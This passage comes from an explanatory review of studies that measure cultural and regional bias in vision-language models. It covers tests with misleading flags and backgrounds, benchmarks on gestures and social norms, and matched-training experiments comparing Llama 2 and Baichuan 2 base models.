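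The 16 models tested averaged 72.4 per cent accuracy for the Americas, 70.8 for Oceania, 68.8 for Europe, 66.5 for Africa and 66.4 for Asia. Liu and colleagues attribute this ranking to training data centred on English and the West, but their "Americas" include Latin America, so the top score isn't purely Western. The gap between regions also varies widely by model. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 63.3 per cent for the Americas and 53.8 for Asia, while GPT-4o scored between 88.7 and 90.9 in every region. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, as it did for ALM-bench.

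Every model scored highest on questions about symbols and customs within a described scene, although these should be the hardest. GPT-4o got 96.2 per cent of them right, against 84.7 per cent of the questions that ask what a picture shows. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added context helps models connect what an image shows with its meaning. A simpler explanation is that the text reveals the answer. The question about Peking opera describes the costumes in words, and its wrong options include the weather and the importance of technology. Someone who had never seen the photograph, or any Chinese opera, would probably choose the correct answer, "social status and role".

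For the questions about what a picture shows, Liu and colleagues asked models to describe the image in detail and compare the options before answering. This never helped, and in most cases it lowered accuracy significantly because the models invented details. They infer that a model may have learned to associate similar pictures with a name without learning which features identify the object, such as the round base and long neck of an Ethiopian coffee pot.

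### What fine-tuning changed

Liu and colleagues then trained several open models on 196,673 further questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for identifying what a picture shows rose from 51.2 to 88.0 per cent, and the gap between the regions where it scored best and worst shrank from 9.5 points to 1.3. The training set used different photographs from the test but covered every concept in it, and GPT-4o wrote the questions for both. The model could therefore have learned the names and facts it needed, as well as the style of the questions.

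The team trained separate copies of LLaVA on data from one continent each to test how well the training carried over to other continents. The copy trained on Africa scored 85.8 per cent on African pictures and about 70 to 73 per cent on those from elsewhere. The copy trained on Oceania scored 84.0 per cent on pictures from Oceania and 63 to 65 per cent on the rest. Even on pictures from other continents, both copies did better than LLaVA without this training, which scored 51.2 per cent overall.

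Some of this transfer probably has little to do with culture. Pictures from Fiji and Australia can't teach a model much about Nigerian dress, yet training on Oceania brought the model's score on African pictures to 64.1 per cent. It had presumably become better at answering the kind of question GPT-4o writes. A small part of the training data produced most of the improvement, which also suggests this. CVQA is a stricter test because people wrote its questions. The fully trained LLaVA improved by an average of 7 per cent on CVQA, which is a more believable estimate of what it had learned about other cultures.

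Training a model on new material can make it worse at what it learned earlier. Liu and colleagues checked for this with ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. No model's score changed by more than a point. The training and both tests were in English, so the results don't show whether any model got worse at Amharic or whether the cultural gains would carry over to questions in Amharic.

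### A false flag beside the dish

A photograph of a kimono at a shrine contains two clues to Japan, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Two teams separated the clues by adding something from another country. If a model recognises an Ethiopian coffee pot by its shape, a Kenyan flag in the corner should not change its answer.

For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2026), Irawan, Hanif and colleagues made 5,208 altered pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. In some they pasted a small flag into the top right corner, a small landmark into the bottom left, or both. For others, an image generator redrew the object in a scene from the wrong country, with the flag or landmark in the background. Each false cue came from a country or object very close to the real one or very far from it. The English-only prompt asked for the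 item's name and the country from which it "originally comes".

Pasted cues lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on average, and redrawn scenes lowered it by 17.3. Flags lowered accuracy much more than landmarks did. The next table, from the full results in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, shows the percentage of items for which six of the 14 model settings identified the correct country. "Near" and "far" refer to the distance between the item's country and the false country suggested by the cue.

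| Model | No false cue | Pasted landmark, near | Pasted flag, far | Pasted flag, near | Redrawn with flag, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (most reasoning) | 66.7 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 49.3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 55.0 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 52.3 | 47.4 | 34.6 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.9 | 38.4 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
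| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.5 | 23.7 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.1 |

In the two columns for pasted flags, GPT-5 and Gemini mostly ignored a flag from a distant country but often followed one from a neighbouring country. They seem to have used the object to narrow the choice to a region and the flag to choose a country within it. This is reasonable, since flags in real photographs usually match the scene and neighbouring countries often share dishes and dress, but it does show that the models were uncertain about the object. Qwen3-VL 8B did almost equally badly with either flag, which suggests that it took the country from the flag and hardly used the object.

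Gemini's written reasoning shows how a flag influenced its reading of a wide-sleeved, embroidered garment. It first placed the style in West or Central Africa, then identified the flag of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, favoured that country and searched for a Congolese name for the garment. Across the models, Irawan and colleagues found no significant benefit from more reasoning, with or without false cues.

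The redrawn scenes are harder to interpret than the pasted flags because a generator that puts a stew on a new table may also alter the stew. The team rated a sample of these images 4.49 out of 5 for how natural they looked, but the rating did not measure whether the dish was still the right one. A pasted flag leaves the object untouched, so the losses it causes are clearer evidence that models rely on surface cues.

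### Dishes in the wrong street

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested only food in *World in a Frame*, but used many more pictures. They cut 247 dishes out of their surroundings and placed them on plain white. They then used image-editing models to add a second dish, a background showing a street or landmark from one of five continents, or both. This produced about 23,000 images, which people checked, rejecting bad ones. Ten models had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it, again in English only.

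| Setting | Correct country, per cent | Correct name, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Dish alone | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| With a second dish | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| With a background | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| With both | 14.6 | 9.8 |

Adding a second dish hardly changed the average accuracy for countries, but adding a background cut it by more than half. GPT-5 fell from 48.7 to 25.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 45.7 to 28.6. To check whether the cause was cultural, Kim and colleagues replaced the distracting items with an apple, a car, a pair of scissors or a teddy bear. These neutral objects generally lowered Gemini's accuracy by the same amount as the cultural items or by less.

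However, a teddy bear is a poor control for a whole street, though a fair one for a second dish. The editing model was also instructed to turn the dish to the angle from which a seated diner would see it. Some of the loss may therefore come from the dish being harder to recognise. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence. Across the altered pictures, 15 per cent of answers moved to the distracting item's country and another 12 per cent to a different country on the same continent. Models also did best when the dish and its surroundings came from the same country.

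Labelling errors may also help explain the low starting score. The published list of dishes puts karaage, Japanese fried chicken, under Kenya, and khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, under Sudan. If the team used those labels to mark the answers, correct answers about these dishes would have been marked wrong. Such errors would affect all four settings, so they cast more doubt on the 26.1 per cent than on the fall from it.

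Kim and colleagues also gathered 100 real photographs of two or more dishes, half with food from one culture and half with food from different ones. Average accuracy in identifying a dish's country was 76.3 per cent when the neighbouring food came from the same culture, 60.9 per cent when it didn't, and 69.4 per cent when the dish was cropped out and shown alone. Neighbouring food can therefore raise or lower accuracy even in unedited photographs, depending on its culture. The set doesn't test foreign backgrounds, which lowered accuracy most in the edited pictures.

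Telling two open models to concentrate on the dish helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning on 5,000 mixed pictures produced statistically significant gains, though scores stayed low. With a background present, Ovis2.5-9B rose from 5.7 to 8.6 per cent and InternVL3-8B from 2.1 to 4.2. These gains are small compared with those in CultureVLM, where the models chose from a list and no picture contained a deliberately false clue. Asking the models to reason step by step sometimes made them rely more on the background, much as it had led Liu's models to invent details.

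### Which country a model falls back on

Many of the models' wrong guesses are non-Western countries, so a simple preference for the West doesn't explain the errors. Irawan and colleagues looked at cases where a model was wrong but had not followed the false cue. GPT-5 guessed India most often, then China and Japan, and every other model had India and China among its three most frequent wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that models often assigned African and Asian dishes on a plain background to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States. Models therefore seem to fall back on whichever well-photographed country looks plausible. For an Ethiopian stew that may be India, which is no more useful to an Ethiopian than a Western answer.

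In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked models only to identify the country for photographs from Country211, a worldwide collection. They asked both with and without answer options. Performance varied significantly, and the researchers conclude that the models inherit biases from their pre-training data and scale.

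Theirs is the only study in this group that set the task in several languages rather than only in English. It also used adversarial settings, which aim to mislead the model. But asking for a country tests little knowledge of a language, because the same short question fits every photograph and the answer is just a country's name. A model could pass in Amharic by memorising one sentence and still be unable to follow a question about the third cup of coffee.

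## Tests with gestures and social norms

A gesture can mislead a model even when the picture is clear and contains no false clue, such as a pasted flag, because the same hand shape means different things in different countries. Crossed fingers are a wish for luck in the United States, but in parts of Vietnam they can cause deep offence, particularly to women. A close-up of the hand shows neither meaning, so to advise a visitor to Vietnam, a model has to recognise the gesture, know what it means there and use that knowledge in its answer.

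An emblematic gesture, such as crossed fingers, has a fixed conventional meaning that works without speech and can differ between communities. The hand movements that accompany speech follow more universal patterns and cause fewer misunderstandings. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of two American presidents, Richard Nixon, who offended audiences in South America with a double OK sign, and George H. W. Bush, who offended audiences in Australia with a palm-inward V-sign.

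### MC-SIGNS: 25 gestures in 85 countries

Their test, MC-SIGNS, checks whether AI models can identify the countries where a gesture is offensive. It covers 85 countries and 25 gestures, including the thumbs-up, the V-sign and showing the sole of the foot. It includes 288 of the 2,125 possible pairs of gesture and country. The team took 181 of these from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies that describe the gesture as offensive in that country. Another 43 complete the list for the United States and Canada. Guides rarely mention places where a gesture is harmless, so the team got the last 64 by asking GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet where people might accept gestures that Americans find rude.

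The team then recruited 268 annotators from 51 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Finding enough people in each of the 85 countries would have been too difficult, so annotators judged gestures for their own part of the world, such as South-East Asia or Western Africa. Someone could therefore rate a gesture for a neighbouring country. About five people rated each combination of gesture and country as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive. The team asked them to set aside their own reaction and consider whether anyone in the country might object, including older people and minorities.

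A gesture counts as offensive in a country if at least three of the five annotators rated it hateful, offensive or rude, or if even one rated it hateful. Under this cautious threshold, the OK sign counts as offensive in the United States. Four annotators rated it harmless there, but one rated it hateful because white supremacists have used it as a code, so a model that calls it harmless gets the item wrong. The team repeated the analysis, counting a gesture as offensive only if all five annotators objected, and the models' results were similar.

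### Catching offence and raising false alarms

In the main test, each VLM saw a picture of a gesture, read the name of a country and chose one of the same four ratings. The prompts were in English. Yerukola and colleagues scored the answers with two measures:

recall = offensive gestures the model flags ÷ all offensive gestures

specificity = harmless gestures the model leaves unflagged ÷ all harmless gestures

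A model that flags every gesture has a recall of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero, so neither figure means much without the other. If a model flags gestures at random, the two figures add up to about 100 per cent, no matter how many it flags.

GPT-4o caught most of the offensive gestures, with a recall of 87 per cent, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, with a specificity of 42 per cent. The models that over-flagged, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 11B and Chameleon, had recalls of 70 to 87 per cent and specificities of 30 to 42 per cent. Others, such as InstructBLIP, did no better than chance.

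The answer options may explain part of the over-flagging. Three of the four are grades of offence, so a model that picked at random would have a recall of 75 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent. The prompt also included an instruction to consider religious, generational, historical and minority perspectives, which encourages models to look for offence. GPT-4o clearly did better than random choice, because its recall and specificity add up to 129, compared with 100 for random choice. A model at the bottom of both ranges would not have done better than random choice.

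These models flagged gestures more often when the prompt added a setting, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community gathering in Vietnam. Their recall rose to between 80 and 94 per cent, but their specificity fell to between 15 and 33 per cent.

The team also concludes that models classify gestures more accurately in an American context than elsewhere. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, was right 65 per cent of the time for the United States and 48.3 per cent for other countries. GPT-4o doesn't fit this pattern. On a small set of gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it was right 86.7 per cent of the time for the other countries and only 30 per cent for the United States. A model that flags most gestures as offensive will score well wherever they are offensive, even if it has learned nothing about the country.

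### "Can I use this gesture?"

Ten of the gestures are harmless or friendly in the United States. For these, the team asked a more practical question, such as whether one could use the pictured gesture to wish someone luck in Vietnam. The table shows how often each model approved a gesture that is offensive in the country named.

| Model | Offensive gestures approved, per cent |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 90.5 |
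| Llama 3.2 11B | 90.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.8 |
| Chameleon | 47.4 |
| PaliGemma | 15.5 |
| Phi-3 Vision | 12.9 |

These error rates appear to cover only countries where the gesture offends, so the right answer is always no. A model that rejected every gesture would have an error rate of zero, and one that approved every gesture would have a rate of 100 per cent. Phi-3 Vision and PaliGemma may therefore have lower error rates only because they reject gestures more often. Some of the high error rates could likewise come from a tendency to approve gestures. To separate these tendencies from knowledge of gestures, the test would also need to include countries where the gesture is welcome.

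The test is also small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/116, which suggests that the test covers 58 combinations of gesture and country, each asked about in two wordings.

GPT-4o seems to contradict itself. When asked to rate gestures that are harmless in the United States, it recognised 86.7 per cent of the cases in which they are offensive abroad. When asked whether such gestures suited a friendly purpose, it approved 82.8 per cent. The two sets of countries differ, but if both rates held for the same cases, GPT-4o would have called at least 69.5 per cent of them offensive and also approved them. It may use what it has learned about a gesture only when the question mentions offence. The wording of the question also suggests an answer, as did the question about which festival a fire belonged to.

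Results from other kinds of AI system are firmer evidence of an American default, because a general tendency to answer yes or to answer no can't explain them. The team asked two image generators for scenes such as a person in Vietnam wishing someone luck. DALL-E 3 drew the American gesture in 84.1 per cent of cases where it would offend, and Imagen 3 in 60.5 per cent. When asked which gesture people in a given country use for such a purpose, the text-only GPT-4 suggested the offensive one 36.2 per cent of the time.

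### NormViz: two pictures that differ in one detail

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) presents NormViz-Bench, a test with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in the relevant behaviour and always have different labels, so a model can't succeed by repeating one answer. In one Japanese example, a guest at a celebration gives a plate decorated with four koi, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". In the other image, the plate has three koi and carries no special meaning.

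The model receives each image separately, with an English prompt that names the country. It has to classify the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. Besides gestures and greetings, the test covers table manners, gifts, clothing and rituals.

The team took the norms from three existing text collections and used GPT-4o to select those that a picture could show. Google's Imagen 3 generated both images for 65.2 per cent of the pairs. For another 27.6 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash edited one generated image to make the other, for example by turning a red envelope yellow. The remaining 7.2 per cent are real photographs from the web. The team then hired 212 annotators from the 16 countries, three for each pair, and let them assign the labels freely. It kept a pair only if most annotators agreed on both labels and accepted that the images concerned the same norm. Fewer than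 four in ten of the 8,456 candidate pairs met these conditions.

The main score is group accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model classifies both images correctly. Random guessing among three labels gives ⅓ × ⅓, or 11.1 per cent, and six of the 21 models scored below that. A model that gives every image the same label scores zero, as PaliGemma 2 did. An earlier version of PaliGemma 2 was one of the models that rarely approved a gesture in MC-SIGNS.

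Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 25.3 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model, scored 23.0, GPT-5.2 scored 22.7 and GPT-4o 16.3. GPT-4o did barely better than would a model that ignored the pictures and guessed at random between "meaningful" and "neutral" for each image. In 63.7 per cent of the pairs, one image is meaningful and the other neutral, so such a model would score 0.637 × ½ × ½, or 15.9 per cent.

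Models had most trouble recognising inappropriate behaviour. On F1, the measure also used in *CROPE*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53.8 for this label, GPT-4o 20.5 and GPT-5.2 17.9. Since 18.2 per cent of the images are inappropriate, GPT-4o's score means it identified at most about 24 per cent of them, unless it flagged images less accurately than chance. In MC-SIGNS, the same model identified 87 per cent of the offensive gestures. The answer options may explain part of the difference, since three out of four meant offence in MC-SIGNS and only one out of three does here. The subtler pictures may explain the rest. The MC-SIGNS results therefore do not show that VLMs are generally too quick to see offence.

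Real photographs were harder than generated images. Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 58.4 on separately generated images, 52.6 on edited ones and 37.0 on photographs. On photographs it scored below GPT-5.2 (40.5) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (41.3). Its overall lead may therefore be partly due to other Google models having made most of the images. But there were only about 236 pairs of photographs, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

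Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models do worst on countries of the Global South, but their results don't show a general advantage for the West. India and Kenya were the hardest countries, with 17 of the 21 models scoring below their own overall average on each. But 15 models also scored below their average on the United States, the same number as on China, Peru and Vietnam, and Egypt and Brazil were among the easiest countries. The United States has only 92 pairs, compared with 410 for Vietnam, and the norms in the set may be subtler for some countries than for others.

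### Seeing the detail and judging it

A model may misclassify an image of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice because it failed to detect their position or because it has not learned that the position matters. To separate these explanations, the team gave the models the short text behind each image, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", once with the image and once in place of it. The table shows group accuracy in per cent.

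| Model | Image alone | Image and description | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6 | 28.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Average of the 12 best models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

GPT-5.2's score doubled when it received a written description of the scene instead of the image. Its F1 for inappropriate behaviour more than tripled, from 17.9 to 56.5. So GPT-5.2 could identify many of these behaviours as offensive from text but had failed to recognise them in the pictures.

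The descriptions not only replace the model's own perception of the image but also direct it to the detail it should judge. A picture of a meal contains dishes, clothes, furniture and people, while the description covers little besides the chopsticks. The gain therefore combines better perception with help in deciding what is relevant, and the team treats the results as generous upper limits.

Most models did better with the description alone than with the description and the image together. Yerukola and colleagues suggest that models connect images and words poorly when the content is cultural, so the image acts as noise. Lanterns, traditional dress or festive food in the picture might also push the model towards answering "culturally meaningful", even when the behaviour is neutral. That would resemble the effect of the false flags and foreign streets, but the experiment doesn't test this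 explanation.

Even with the description alone, GPT-5.2 failed on more than half of the pairs. The team infers that judging behaviour by local norms is harder than seeing it. The remaining failures support that inference, but they have several possible causes. The model may not have learned the norm, or it may have learned it but applied it badly. Some of the benchmark's answers may also be debatable, since most of the pairs depend on telling meaningful from neutral. Whether a yellow envelope is neutral or faintly meaningful is much less clear than whether a gift is insulting. In addition, the annotators labelled the images, which don't always match their descriptions exactly. The benchmark has no score for individual people on the same task, so the highest realistic score is unknown.

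A test without a cultural theme separates recognising a gesture from acting on it more cleanly. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) showed models photographs of six hand gestures and placed each gesture in eight situations, such as a building site with a moving crane or a hospital ward. The model had to name the gesture and choose the right safety response, for example stopping a machine or checking with a human. GPT-4o named 98.4 per cent of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3 per cent of the time. When it was told in words what the gesture was, it chose correctly 56.2 per cent of the time.

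GPT-4o gained 20.9 points from the descriptions in NormViz but only 2.9 points from the words in SafeGesture, presumably because it could already recognise nearly every gesture there. SafeGesture also has weaknesses. A fixed rule that ignores the picture and always gives the most common response for each situation scores 58.3 per cent, more than any of the five models. But the 4,800 test items have only 48 independent answers, which the researchers settled among themselves and a few colleagues. The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o is 40.3 to 66.1 per cent, so its true accuracy could be above or below that of the rule. The gap between its accuracy in recognising gestures and in choosing responses is still far too large to be due to sampling error.

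### What training on norms improves

If models lack knowledge of local norms, more examples should help. Yerukola and colleagues therefore built NormViz-Train, a set of about 64,000 generated images, each with an explanation by GPT-4o of what the picture shows and why the behaviour is or isn't appropriate. They took the norms from a collection extracted from web text and used GPT-4o to remove those that also appeared in the test. A different image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, made the pictures, and no people checked the set.

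The next table shows two open models before and after fine-tuning, with Gemini 3 Flash for comparison.

| Measure | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group accuracy, per cent | 14.9 → 27.7 | 19.6 → 26.7 | 25.3 |
| F1, inappropriate behaviour | 12.1 → 29.8 | 19.3 → 35.0 | 53.8 |
| F1, neutral behaviour | 41.3 → 62.6 | 50.5 → 57.1 | 51.9 |
| Average F1, real photographs | 28.2 → 36.4 | 32.6 → 35.9 | 37.0 |

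Both trained models scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on group accuracy but remained far behind it in recognising inappropriate behaviour, the skill that matters most to someone who wants to avoid giving offence. The smaller model gained 15 to 25 points in southern Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but lost 11.5 points on Argentina.

Much of the improvement may come from better use of the three labels rather than from new knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter model's largest gain in F1 was on neutral behaviour, where the correct answer is that the scene has no special meaning. The best results also came from a training mix weighted towards meaningful images and their neutral counterparts, which make up most of the test.

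A further experiment supports this reading. The team made another training set from the same norms as the test, with new pictures. With about 32,000 images and an even mix of labels, the smaller model scored 23.9 per cent, compared with 23.2 after training on other norms, and the larger one scored 26.7, compared with 24.5. The gains should have been large if missing norms were the main obstacle. The team concludes that a lack of information about the norms isn't what limits this kind of training.

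That conclusion seems to conflict with the view that the models' main weakness is cultural knowledge. The models may have already learned many of the norms but been unable to connect them with pictures, as GPT-5.2's improvement with descriptions suggests. Or this form of fine-tuning may change how a model answers more than it changes the model's knowledge. The training used a very low learning rate, so each example altered the model only slightly. Testing the trained models on written questions about the same norms would help to decide between these explanations.

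### Languages and models not yet tested

No published test appears to pair an image of a gesture with a question in a low-resource language. MC-SIGNS and NormViz use English questions that name a country, so they can't show whether a model that can answer a question about crossed fingers in English could also answer it in Amharic. The MC-SIGNS annotators also explained the gestures in English, which may have lost some nuance.

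The closest test with native-language queries is about objects more than gestures. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CROSS, which covers 16 countries, including Ethiopia and Nigeria, and 14 languages, including Amharic and Hausa. Each request looks harmless until the model considers the picture. In one, the user wants to buy a housewarming gift for a colleague in Iran who likes things made of glass, and the picture shows wine glasses. Alcohol is illegal in Iran, so a good reply points out the problem and suggests another gift.

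GPT-4o graded the replies, partly on whether they recognised the relevant norm. Most models did worse in the local languages than in English. On the larger part of the test, GPT-4o's own replies recognised the norm in 20.3 per cent of cases in English and 13.5 per cent in the local languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 45.7 to 39.4 per cent, and the open Llama 4 Maverick from 27.1 to 18.0. The comparison is inexact because the English set includes two additional versions of each request. GPT-4o also translated the requests, and the researchers checked only some of the translations. The main results pool the local languages, so they give no separate figure for Amharic or Hausa.

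CROSS has a version of the always-no problem. Qwen2.5-VL 3B appeared to follow local norms more often in the local languages (40.5 per cent) than in English (25.6 per cent). Qiu and colleagues read replies from this model and the 7B version and found that the models often hadn't recognised the picture, so their replies contained no specific advice that could break a norm.

Training GPT-4o for the task raised its recognition of norms from 20.3 to 80.4 per cent, a far larger gain than NormViz-Train produced. But every request in CROSS contains a hidden violation, so a model can raise its score by learning to expect one. The score doesn't show how often the trained model would warn people about acceptable gifts.

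The tests of gestures and norms also lag behind the models people now use. The eight VLMs in MC-SIGNS date from 2024 or earlier. NormViz includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash but no Claude model, and neither study covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. *The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025) has results for two models newer than those in NormViz on a related task, rating how closely signs from a sign language resemble their meanings. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.774 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranking of the signs and 0.612 for GPT-5.4's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This task measures how well a model detects a likeness between a hand movement and its meaning, but not whether it can identify that crossed fingers, which look the same everywhere, can offend in Vietnam.

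## Training experiments: the language model's share in the bias

Testing a finished VLM can show that it misreads a gesture or a festival, but not which part of its training caused the error. Comparing released models doesn't identify the cause either. *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2024) tested six released models on material from the West and East Asia. One of them, mBLIP, is built on a multilingual language model. With English prompts, it had the smallest Western bias of the six in judging the emotions that paintings evoke, but the largest in answering questions about photographs. The six models also differ in size and training data, and any of these differences could explain either result.

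To isolate a cause, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect. They can take two base language models that differ as little as possible except in the language of their training text, join each to the same vision encoder using the same pictures, and give both the same test. If one does better on photographs from China, its base model is the likely reason. Training large models this way would be very expensive, so the VLMs in these experiments are small, with at most nine billion parameters.

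### Six matched models

Ananthram and colleagues built six VLMs by combining two base language models with three versions of the same training data. Both base models have seven billion parameters and were trained on about two trillion tokens of text. For Llama 2, from the American company Meta, about 90 per cent of that text was English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. Baichuan 2, from a Chinese company, was trained on a balanced mix of the two languages. The team froze the weights of both base models and trained a small set of added weights, to preserve more of what the models had learned from text.

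The training data consisted of 595,375 captioned pictures and 157,712 visual instruction examples. The team used the English original, a machine translation into Chinese, and a bilingual version with half of the examples in each language. The pictures were the same in all three versions.

Each model then took three tests:

- **Objects.** The model named household objects in photographs from Dollar Street, a collection of pictures taken in homes around the world.
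- **Questions.** The model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. The East Asian questions came from CVQA. Most of the Western ones came from A-OKVQA, a set that English speakers wrote about mainly North American and European pictures.
- **Emotions in art.** The model said which emotion a painting evokes. English and Chinese speakers had labelled the same paintings, most of them by Western artists. The team looked separately at paintings to which one group gave a positive emotion and the other a negative one.

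To compare the models, the team calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = score on Western examples ÷ score on East Asian examples

A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the model scores twice as high on the Western examples. When prompted in Chinese, the Llama model correctly answered 51.0 per cent of the Western questions and 34.1 per cent of the Chinese ones, a ratio of 51.0 ÷ 34.1 = 1.50. The Baichuan model scored 55.5 and 47.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.17.

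The next table gives percentage scores, with the Western score first, for models trained on data in the same language as the prompt. For objects and questions, it compares English-speaking countries with China.

| Test and prompt language | Llama 2, scores | Ratio | Baichuan 2, scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, English | 81.2 and 72.1 | 1.13 | 75.7 and 70.5 | 1.07 |
| Objects, Chinese | 60.8 and 52.9 | 1.15 | 69.7 and 58.5 | 1.19 |
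| Questions, English | 64.4 and 43.4 | 1.48 | 62.0 and 42.8 | 1.45 |
| Questions, Chinese | 51.0 and 34.1 | 1.50 | 55.5 and 47.6 | 1.17 |
| Art with opposed emotions, English | 24.9 and 7.2 | 3.45 | 24.1 and 8.9 | 2.71 |
| Art with opposed emotions, Chinese | 20.7 and 8.4 | 2.47 | 30.6 and 24.9 | 1.23 |

### What the base model changed

On questions about photographs, the choice of base model hardly affected the ratio in English but made a large difference in Chinese. With Chinese prompts, the Baichuan model scored 13.5 points higher than the Llama model on the Chinese photographs and 4.5 points higher on the Western ones. The Baichuan model had probably learned more about China from its training text, because a better grasp of Chinese would help with both sets and wouldn't explain why the gain was three times as large for photographs from China.

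The Baichuan model even did better on the Chinese photographs when asked in Chinese (47.6 per cent) than in English (42.8), but the language of the training data changed along with the language of the prompt. The bilingual version avoids this problem because the same model answers in both languages, and it shows the same pattern. Its score on Chinese photographs rose from 38.3 per cent with English prompts to 43.4 with Chinese ones, while its score on Western photographs fell from 56.5 to 51.9. By contrast, most small models in CVQA and Afri-MCQA did worse when asked in the local language.

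The result was weaker when the team added countries such as France and Japan. The ratio with Chinese prompts was then 1.29 with Llama 2 and 1.16 with Baichuan 2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The largest effects came from the paintings with opposed emotions. With Chinese prompts, changing the base model from Llama 2 to Baichuan 2 cut the ratio from 2.47 to 1.23. With English prompts, it fell from 3.45 to 2.71. The team calls this second fall significant, but the published p-value is 0.081, above their threshold of 0.05. On the full set of paintings, the fall with English prompts was smaller (from 2.20 to 1.98) but significant.

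The right ratio for these paintings is not obvious. No single answer can match both groups, so a ratio of 1 means only that a model agrees with each group equally often. A model that adapted to the person asking would agree more often with Chinese speakers when asked in Chinese, giving a ratio below 1. Even the Baichuan model did not meet that standard, because it still agreed with English speakers more often.

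The base model made no significant difference for objects. The Baichuan model's ratio rose significantly, from 1.07 to 1.19, when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English. So the language of a base model's training text seems to matter more for interpreting a picture than for naming objects such as a toothbrush or a stove.

### Adding a second language to the picture data

Training on bilingual data did not consistently change the ratios for objects or questions, but it lowered accuracy on questions in both regions and for both base models. The Llama model's score on Western questions in English, for instance, fell from 64.4 to 52.1 per cent. The bilingual data contains only half as many examples in each language, which may explain the drop.

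On art, training on bilingual data widened the gap between answers to English and Chinese prompts. With English prompts, the Baichuan model's ratio for paintings with opposed emotions rose from 2.71 to 5.50. With Chinese prompts, the Llama model's ratio on the full set of paintings fell from 1.82 to 1.40. Ananthram and colleagues suggest that bilingual data ties each prompt language more closely to its speakers' views, especially for English. If so, the rise to 5.50 partly reflects adaptation to the user, although it looks like a severe increase in bias.

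The team concludes that multilingual fusion data can't replace large amounts of multilingual text. Their experiment supports this only for translated data, because the Chinese version used the same pictures as the English one, with machine-translated captions. It did not test captions written in China about pictures taken there.

### Reading the hidden states

The team also looked for a mechanism inside the models. Each layer of a language model produces a vector called a hidden state, and the model normally converts only the last one into a word. The logit lens applies that conversion to the earlier states too, to show which words they are closest to. The team used it on the paintings with opposed emotions, kept only the words to which the model gave a probability above 40 per cent, and counted how many were English and how many were Chinese.

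The last states of the Llama model trained to answer in Chinese matched 51,387 English words and 135 Chinese ones, while those of the corresponding Baichuan model matched 22,363 English and 12,905 Chinese words. Llama 2 may therefore have written fluent Chinese while relying mainly on English associations. Later studies of English-centred processing have pursued this idea.

Some of the difference may come from the vocabularies. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, derived from mostly English text, whereas Baichuan 2 has 125,000. A hidden state can match a Chinese word only if the vocabulary contains a suitable token. The hidden states also don't explain the modest gains with English prompts, since the Baichuan model's last states matched no Chinese words when it was prompted in English.

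The team then compared the words with the reasons the annotators had written for their choices. At the last layer, the words from the Chinese-language Llama model were 1.76 times as similar to the English speakers' reasons as to the Chinese speakers' reasons. The figure for the Baichuan model was 1.30. Both models' associations were thus closer to those of English speakers than to those of Chinese speakers, but the difference was smaller for Baichuan.

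### Weak points in the inference

Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 differ in more than the language of their training text. Their makers disclose little else about the text, which could also differ in subject or quality. Baichuan's makers give few details of how they trained the model on human preferences, and such training could affect how a model describes emotions. The team also trained only one model for each combination, so the p-values show how much a difference might depend on the choice of test examples, but not whether it would recur with another pair of base models or a second training run.

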